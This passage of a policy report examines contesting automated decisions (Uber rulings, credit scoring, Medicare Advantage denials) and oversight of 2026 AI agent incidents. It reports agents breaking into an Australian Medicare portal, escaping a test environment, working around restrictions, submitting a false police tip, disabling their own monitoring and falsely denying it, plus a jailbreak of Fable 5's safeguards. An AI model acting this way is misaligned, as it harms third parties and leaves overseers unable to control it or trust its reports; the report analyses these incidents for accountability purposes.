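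A company can avoid Article 22 by putting a person between the software and the decision, so courts have had to consider how much that person must do. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against Uber and a rival, Ola. Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków had investigated every suspected fraud by hand. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act." Uber had closed the drivers' accounts without first hearing their side. The court also found no example of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and then deciding the case on the basis of that conversation.

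The court also treated the software that assigned rides, set prices and calculated fraud scores as making automated decisions. This matters because a company can reduce a driver's income without closing their account.

In October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling the drivers had won. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

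### What counts as an explanation

To contest a decision, drivers first need to know why the company made it. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on this in cases about credit scores, which resemble the scores that platforms give drivers.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. Firms therefore cannot avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions just by having one calculate the score and another send the refusal.

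The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires the company using the system to describe, at the customer's request, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable method is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it.

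A driver who is told only that she was suspended for "suspicious activity" has nothing to dispute. A more useful explanation might be that the software flagged three detours on 6 May and would not have suspended her for two. She could then show that a road was closed.

Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company may need to keep some of its fraud detection signals secret but shouldn't be the only judge of which ones.

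In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it sets conditions under which companies may automate decisions, instead of giving individuals a right. PPC Land points out that under the proposed text, a company that met the conditions could leave a decision entirely to software even if a person could have made it.

### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the EU adopted more specific rules for platforms, the Platform Work Directive. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. If a platform controls their work, the directive presumes they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five of these workers as independent contractors, which denies them a minimum wage and other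 protections.

The directive also covers management by software. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and may not process data about their emotional or psychological state. Only a person can decide to suspend or remove a worker. The platform must give written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect, and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. Its reviewers must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. These protections also cover many self-employed workers, so a platform cannot avoid them by showing that its workers are not employees.

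Platforms must also consult workers' representatives about changes to these systems and provide a private channel through which workers can talk to one another. These duties strengthen what Hirschman called voice, and they address the danger that software can penalize workers for acting together. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that the delivery company Deliveroo had reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike.

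Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Stawiska (2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*) writes that unions warn some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws.

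A worker generally cannot sue a private company under a directive until her country has passed a law to implement it. A driver in Berlin can still use the GDPR, but cannot yet rely on the directive's two-week deadline. The directive will not protect a driver in London, because Britain has left the EU.

### Predicting how long a patient will need care

American patients have a longer-established appeals system, and insurers publish figures on how often people use it. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, but more than half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which it pays a private insurer a largely fixed amount for each member. The insurer must cover what traditional Medicare covers, but it saves money when it refuses a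 treatment. For many services it requires prior authorisation, meaning it must agree to pay before the patient gets the care.

Members can change plans each year, but going back to traditional Medicare can be harder than it looks. Traditional Medicare leaves patients with costs that many of them cover through extra insurance, and in most states insurers can usually refuse to sell that coverage to someone who is already ill. As a result, the members with the most reason to leave their plan may have the fewest alternatives.

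In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. Their case concerns nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient with records of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care even when doctors said the patient needed more time. The health news outlet STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the tool's predictions.

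UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The company describes the tool as a guide that helps staff, families and care homes plan what a patient will need.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two go ahead, both about whether UnitedHealth had broken its contract with members. The plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from first going through every stage of Medicare's appeals process. The ruling did not decide whether their allegations were true.

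As with the risk team in Kraków, the company's answer leaves open whether reviewers are free to depart from the prediction. A doctor's signature on every refusal adds little if the insurer marks staff down for doing so. The best evidence would be how often reviewers departed from the prediction and what happened to them when they did. Under the European court's Schufa ruling, a tool that only advises can still count as making the decision. Medicare's rules have no such test, but in 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they must look at the individual patient and that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage.

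### Screening in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026 the government began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other software to screen requests for services that the government regards as prone to waste, fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Software may help approve a request, but only a qualified clinician may refuse one.

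The companies get a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to refuse too much care. Officials can reply that unnecessary operations harm patients as well as taxpayers, and that the companies' pay also depends on the quality of their work. Both points are fair, but it is odd to pay the companies for each saving when their job includes telling the government when it should spend.

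Challenging a refusal is also awkward. A doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes, perhaps with better records, but she cannot formally appeal the refusal. She can appeal only after she has treated the patient, billed Medicare and had the bill rejected. A large hospital might risk not being paid for a $20,000 implant, but a small practice probably won't, and without a rejected bill the patient has nothing to appeal.

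Whether this screening works depends on how many of the refused patients needed the treatment. That is harder to find out than the number of refusals, which is not enough to judge the screening because the pilot is meant to refuse some requests.

### A thousand denials

It is difficult to tell how often AI makes mistakes in Medicare Advantage, even with years of data. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted about 53 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024. Insurers fully or partly denied about 4.1 million, or nearly 8%. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These rates cover all denials, whether or not anyone used AI.

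At these rates, patients appeal 120 of every 1,000 denials and win 96 of those appeals, while nobody reviews the 880 denials that patients don't appeal.

The 80% covers only the 120 cases that somebody chose to appeal, so we cannot conclude from it that insurers are wrong 80% of the time. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on the paperwork if she has a strong case. Some appeals also succeed because they supply a missing scan or test result, and in those cases the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. The error rate among the 880 cases that nobody appealed could therefore be well below 80%. It could also be high, if the patients who did not appeal were too ill or confused to do so, or did not know that they could.

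The following table assumes that every successful appeal corrected a mistake and that every failed appeal was rightly rejected.

| Share of the 880 unreviewed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials never corrected | Wrong denials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 96 |
| 5% | 44 | 140 |
| 40% | 352 | 448 |
| 80% | 704 | 800 |

All four rows fit the published rates. Each has a reversal rate of 80%, but the number of people wrongly left without care ranges from 0 to 704. An insurer could improve its reversal rate by rejecting more valid appeals.

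Reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, would show how many were wrong. The inspector general of the US health department did this in 2022 with denials that 15 large insurers had issued during one week in 2019. The reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests for prior authorisation met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80% but still serious. If the same rate applied to the 1,000 denials above, 130 would be wrong and appeals could have corrected at most 96 of them, leaving at least 34 patients wrongly refused. The sample predates much of the present use of AI. Repeating the review every year, with a separate count for decisions that used software, would give the public more information than the current appeal figures do.

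The best-known figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit is the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, which they call the tool's error rate. They also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both figures are right, the error rate is based on about two appeals for every 1,000 denials and provides little evidence of how many of the other 998 were wrong.

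Simet and Bacciarelli report a more informative figure for platform workers. In a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. The second share covers all the deactivated workers surveyed, not only those who appealed. It is still self-reported, and the respondents may not be typical.

### What an appeal needs

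A driver whose account is closed or a patient who is refused an operation knows there is a decision to appeal. Dynamic pay is harder to contest because a driver isn't told when the software offers her £18 for a trip on which it would have offered someone else £24. People may also not know their rights. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system decides about them.

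In draft guidance in 2025, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must do so when warranted. If a reviewer cannot overrule it, the driver is still dominated in Pettit's sense. Reviewers also need enough time and information to form their own view, because a reviewer who sees only the software's score will probably agree with it.

Appeals most need to be fast when waiting causes the harm. Medicare Advantage's formal rules allow fairly quick appeals. A nursing home patient must get at least two days' notice before her coverage ends, and she can ask an independent reviewer for a decision within days. But the UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that patients who won such an appeal sometimes received another notice soon afterwards and had to start again. A quick appeal doesn't help much if the insurer can keep repeating the decision. Courts are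 slower. The drivers who complained in France in 2020 waited until 2026 for the fine and needed another source of income in the meantime.

Help may be the most neglected part of an appeal. A patient recovering from a broken hip has two days to understand a notice, find her records and explain why a prediction is wrong. Usually a relative or a doctor's office does it for her, if anyone does. The drivers in Amsterdam had Worker Info Exchange, which knew how to request the data and could bring a case. Its work with Oxford also showed that 93 out of 114 drivers were earning less, which no single driver's appeal could have revealed. Because an individual appeal corrects only one decision, someone then has to look for the same mistake in all the others, and neither Uber nor a Medicare insurer has much reason to do so.

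Uber can now set pay trip by trip, and insurers can predict how long a patient will need care. Drivers depend on the app for income, and patients depend on the insurer for care that few could afford on their own. Drivers can inspect part of the system by pooling their data, while patients cannot easily see what part a prediction played in a refusal. Both groups have a right to appeal at least some decisions, but the Amsterdam judges found Uber's human review largely symbolic, and about 88% of Medicare Advantage denials go unappealed.

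## Who can inspect incidents: the Australian Medicare breach and the disclosures of 2026

When an AI system misbehaves inside the company that built it, the people affected may hear nothing until the company writes to them. An American patient whose insurer stops paying for her care at least receives a notice. In 2026, an OpenAI system broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (unrelated to the American programme of the same name), and the Australian government heard nothing for almost three months, until OpenAI wrote to it.

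### From the breach to the announcement

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as opening web pages and running code, without a person approving each one. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating agents internally and had asked one to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then got into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

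The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its activity, or that of similar agents, also involved New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

On 21 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported that an agent had escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident led OpenAI to review billions of earlier agent runs, which is how it found the Medicare breach. The table combines the tabled documents with press reports.

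| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell Australia's signals intelligence agency | 88 |
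| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know by now | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 96 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 days to report it. The government then took 13 more days to tell the public.

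The 29 days are the hardest to excuse. According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI misbehaviour, OpenAI had wanted to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It sent its email to an address where the public can report security flaws, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that his colleagues had seen the matter as a technical one and "wanted to contact the technical counterparties," as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Writing to the technicians was sensible, since they had to repair the portal, but somebody also needed to tell a minister that a foreign company's software had broken into a government system. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, adds that the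 acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

The government's own delay had a different cause. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), concludes that officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but none designed for an event like this. They were unsure whether the event was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The review also finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

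### What the records could settle

OpenAI held the most informative record, the agent's log, which would show what the company had asked for and what the agent did at each step. An agency's servers can normally show which requests arrived, but not who gave the agent its task or why it persisted. Everyone else had to rely on traces on the public internet.

*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported two days after the announcement that archived copies of the site appeared to let any visitor reach its data without logging in, so the agent may only have read an open website. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term." Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the log, and OpenAI declined to add to its statement.

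OpenAI's email, which came out later, partly answers the sceptics. The company told Services Australia that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. That is more than reading an open page, even if the portal was poorly protected. OpenAI also reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. Both statements come from the company whose conduct was in question. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence, so officials may have been able to check its claims, but the public could not.

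Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found agent activity that OpenAI had not yet described publicly. It used public records from a website-scanning service to trace agents that had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June, and linked them to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that much of this overlapped with cases it was investigating and that its review would take months. Outsiders can do this kind of work only when an agent happens to leave traces somewhere public.

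### What Australia could demand

Australia had no law that specifically required an AI developer to report such an incident. PM&C's reviewers recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, covering both misaligned behaviour (conduct the developer did not intend) and break-ins by agents. Privacy law matters most when personal information leaks, and OpenAI had found no sign that any had. The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, nevertheless complained that AI companies calling for new rules often overlook existing ones, including those on cyber security.

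Police can demand records in a criminal investigation, and the government considered referring the breach to them. But offences written for human hackers are hard to apply when nobody at the company meant the agent to break in. The review therefore proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

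Parliament could ask questions, but the people it most wanted to hear from could decline to appear. OpenAI and Anthropic both turned down a Senate hearing planned for 1 October, citing short notice, and the Senate cancelled it. Kwon flew to Sydney for a different inquiry on 6 October and began with an apology, but Altman did not attend. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Kwon promised OpenAI would immediately notify those affected, review its agents' tests back to November 2025, and monitor new models more closely during training. "It is better to inform, even with partial information," Kwon said. OpenAI had already apologised in writing in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

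Reputation evidently gave Australia some power over OpenAI, which wants customers, data centres and goodwill there. PM&C's reviewers advised the government to "maximise leverage" by encouraging AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. This fits Emerson's account of power, because it would give the stronger party something to lose. But Australia would have something to lose too, so the government may hesitate to fine a company whose laboratory and jobs it worked to attract.

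In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the government now plans to make breach reporting mandatory and create a new regulator. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that it also plans "significant penalties." Legislation is due in 2027.

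### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic also sent witnesses to the Sydney hearing. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner."

Three days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

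In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so less capable models can cause such incidents too.

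Orr's promise and the Philadelphia complaint can both be accurate because the delay is counted from a different point in each. A company can report an incident within days of discovering it, and the police can still consider the report two months late. Most of OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case also came before its security team had recorded anything.

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Such counts are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a developer that reviews billions of runs will find more incidents than one that reviews a thousand, and a developer that has published none may not have looked.

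### Four levels of inspection

These cases show that "access" is too vague a word, because an outsider may be able to read a provider's reports but not test its model, or test the model but never see the log of an incident.

| Level of inspection | What it can establish | Who has it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the provider has chosen, or has had, to disclose | Everyone |
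| Questions put to a model from outside | How the released version responds to tests | Customers and researchers, under the provider's terms |
| Logs and internal versions | What happened in an incident, and how unreleased models behave | The provider, and sometimes government institutes or hired evaluators by agreement |
| Authority to compel answers | Whether the provider has left something out | Courts, and regulators whose laws give them the power |

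The best-known measure of how much AI developers publish about their models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers in the United States compile. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan and colleagues, gives developers one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how a model is used after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The large frontier developers scored in the middle.

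Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers added new indicators and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages cover different sets of companies and questions. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or the model is safe. Services Australia would not have learned about the events of 19 June from a perfect score.

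Outside testing would not have helped either, because the agent was an internal version that outsiders could not use. Nor can investigators rely on asking a model what it did. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI could catch the false denial because it had other records to check it against.

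Government institutes sometimes get more access. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before general release, usually because the provider agreed to it. They learn what a model can do under test conditions, but someone investigating an incident needs the log of a particular run, which the provider may not want to share.

### Evaluators who depend on someone else's machines

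In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of control that outside evaluators may have. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. To count as independent, evaluators must be able to choose their methods and publish their findings without undue influence, run and repeat their tests, and keep going after the first project ends.

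They applied this to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers coded each project separately and then settled their disagreements. Only two projects reached high independence, one on speech recognition in Uganda and one on sentiment analysis in South African languages. Both teams controlled their design and their resources. Teams that controlled only the design reached partial independence at most. One of these, which built a benchmark called IrokoBench, got its computing from five short-term sources. A researcher who hopes to renew short-term computing credits has a reason not to embarrass the provider.

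The result is less of a discovery than it sounds because, as Adan and colleagues concede, their definition of independence includes the ability to run tests, so it was bound to go along with control over infrastructure. Twelve projects are also too few for statistics. But in one case, the price of hardware cannot explain the limited role credited to African researchers. A Spanish-led study used fetal scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer graphics card, yet its African co-authors received credit for collecting images, not for the design or analysis.

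Not all rich countries are in a strong position either. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling answers in Kiswahili to designing new tests on fraud and phishing, but the published reports never show Kenya or Canada running a model, or indicate whether either wanted to. In the latest exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was well placed to notice the Kiswahili errors, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring software.

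Australia does rather well in this comparison because it ran independent tests in two of the three exercises. But it learned about the Medicare breach from an email, even though it had one of the world's more capable government institutes.

### Deadlines, thresholds and fines

Several laws now require developers to report incidents to a government.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
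|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

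California defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and fines only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay", from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

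If a 72-hour deadline had applied to OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach, Australia would have heard by about 15 August instead of 10 September. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August. But the California law would probably not have applied even if the portal had been in Sacramento. It covers "critical safety incidents," and a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only where this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that copies spending statistics falls far short of that. A high threshold saves officials from reading thousands of trivial reports, but it also means they miss minor incidents that might warn of a major one.

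California's reporting duty requires the developer to report to the state but not to tell the victim. Services Australia would have needed a separate rule to guarantee that it was told.

The American fines are small. A million dollars is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company California can fine, while 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. Publicity may do more than the fines to make companies comply.

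Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could ask how a company searches its logs and how long it takes to notice a problem. Those questions address the 54-day delay before discovery, which reporting deadlines do not. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company a slight incentive to search less, and OpenAI might never have found the Medicare breach if it had not decided to reread its old runs.

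### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The EU has the strongest inspection powers of these governments. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict their sale. It can ask for access to source code and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. These powers are at the fourth level and could open up the third.

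By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue they fall under its research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent was an unreleased version in training and evaluation. Article 2(8) also says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which would seem to include testing on a live government website. The lawyers respond that the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial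 of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody intended the agent to break into anything.

That answer may be right about the wording, but it would produce a strange result. A company that carefully planned a trial on live websites would come under the law, while one that let an agent reach them by accident would not. The Commission can also argue that both companies sell models in Europe, and that signatories of the code of practice agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. A court may have to decide. If the exemption does cover such incidents, Europe's inspectors will have the least authority over internal models, which outsiders already know least about.

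### Reasons to keep some records closed

Providers have good reasons not to publish everything. Attackers could use the log of a break-in to repeat it, and Services Australia needed time to repair the portal before anyone described its weakness. Giving more people access to an internal model gives spies more passwords to steal. Logs of ordinary use contain customers' conversations, including, in the clinic's case, what patients told their doctors. Logs from training can reveal methods that competitors would pay for.

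The privacy argument for withholding the Medicare log is weak, since the agent was working for OpenAI and not for a customer. Security is a better reason, but it weakens once the portal is repaired or shut down.

All these reasons are about who should see a record and when. California lets developers black out parts of their published safety plans to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state also exempts incident reports from its public records law, but will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. EU officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so they can see records that the public cannot, like the judges in the credit-scoring cases.

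A provider could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of an incident's log on the day it finds the incident, at almost no cost. Anthropic already publishes such fingerprints of unpatched vulnerabilities. An inspector who saw the log a year later could use the fingerprint to tell whether anyone had altered the log since, but not whether the log was complete when the company took the fingerprint.

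When an inspection is confidential, the public still has to trust the inspector. The Australian government accepted the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not at first release the findings, which included criticism of its own agencies. Australians learned that nine days had passed between OpenAI's email and the warning to the prime minister's office because a senator asked for the documents.

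OpenAI and Anthropic can run agents at a scale no outsider can monitor, and OpenAI reviewed billions of runs to find its own incidents. Australia and the Philadelphia police relied on the companies to tell them what had happened. The companies hold the logs, and the European Commission has the clearest legal power to demand them, subject to the dispute over research. Services Australia never chose to deal with the agent, so it had no chance to refuse it. It could repair the portal or take it offline only after OpenAI's email arrived.

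## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A week before OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic one letter, and within five hours no customer in any country could use either model. In the Medicare case, Australia could do little except ask OpenAI questions.

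### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

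On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, called officials about a jailbreak its researchers had used to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source, the government telephoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

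On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days before the suspension, which made it unavailable for nearly 19 days.

### Whom the letter named

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic would need an individual licence before it provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not order a shutdown. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the US. The requirement therefore covered a programmer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own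 foreign engineers.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including US citizens, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, not their nationality, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown gave Americans a reason to care about an order that did not cover them.

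| Group | Did the letter require a licence? | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents in the United States | No | Fable 5 on 1 July |
| Foreign nationals in the United States, and users abroad | Yes | Fable 5 on 1 July |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Yes | Permission to use Mythos 5 on 26 June |
| US organisations on the approved list | Only for their foreign staff | Mythos 5, after 26 June |
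| Glasswing partners abroad | Yes | Anthropic was still discussing Mythos 5 with the government on 30 June |

Some of the people the letter covered were working on security and safety. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban reached cyber defenders in partner countries. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. For two weeks the letter also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from working with the models, including some who may have been best able to repair the safeguards.

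### Is using a model remotely an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

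According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act, a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation fits badly, because a concern about Russian military intelligence could justify a licence for sales to Russia and perhaps to middlemen, but does not obviously justify one for sales to a law firm in Ottawa.

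It is also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. The parameters of Fable 5 stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and a user in Lisbon only sends questions and gets answers. American rules do count some transfers inside the country as exports, so if an engineer in Boston hands controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. But that rule covers only releases of technology or source code.

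Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the department might be trying to control. The first is the model's parameters, which are the clearest case because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Controlling only the parameters would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers but no ordinary customers. The second is the model's answers, on the theory that some contain information necessary to develop or use hacking tools already subject to the rules. This would cover those answers but not, for example, help with a French student's essay. The third and broadest is all access to the running model. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use was an export.

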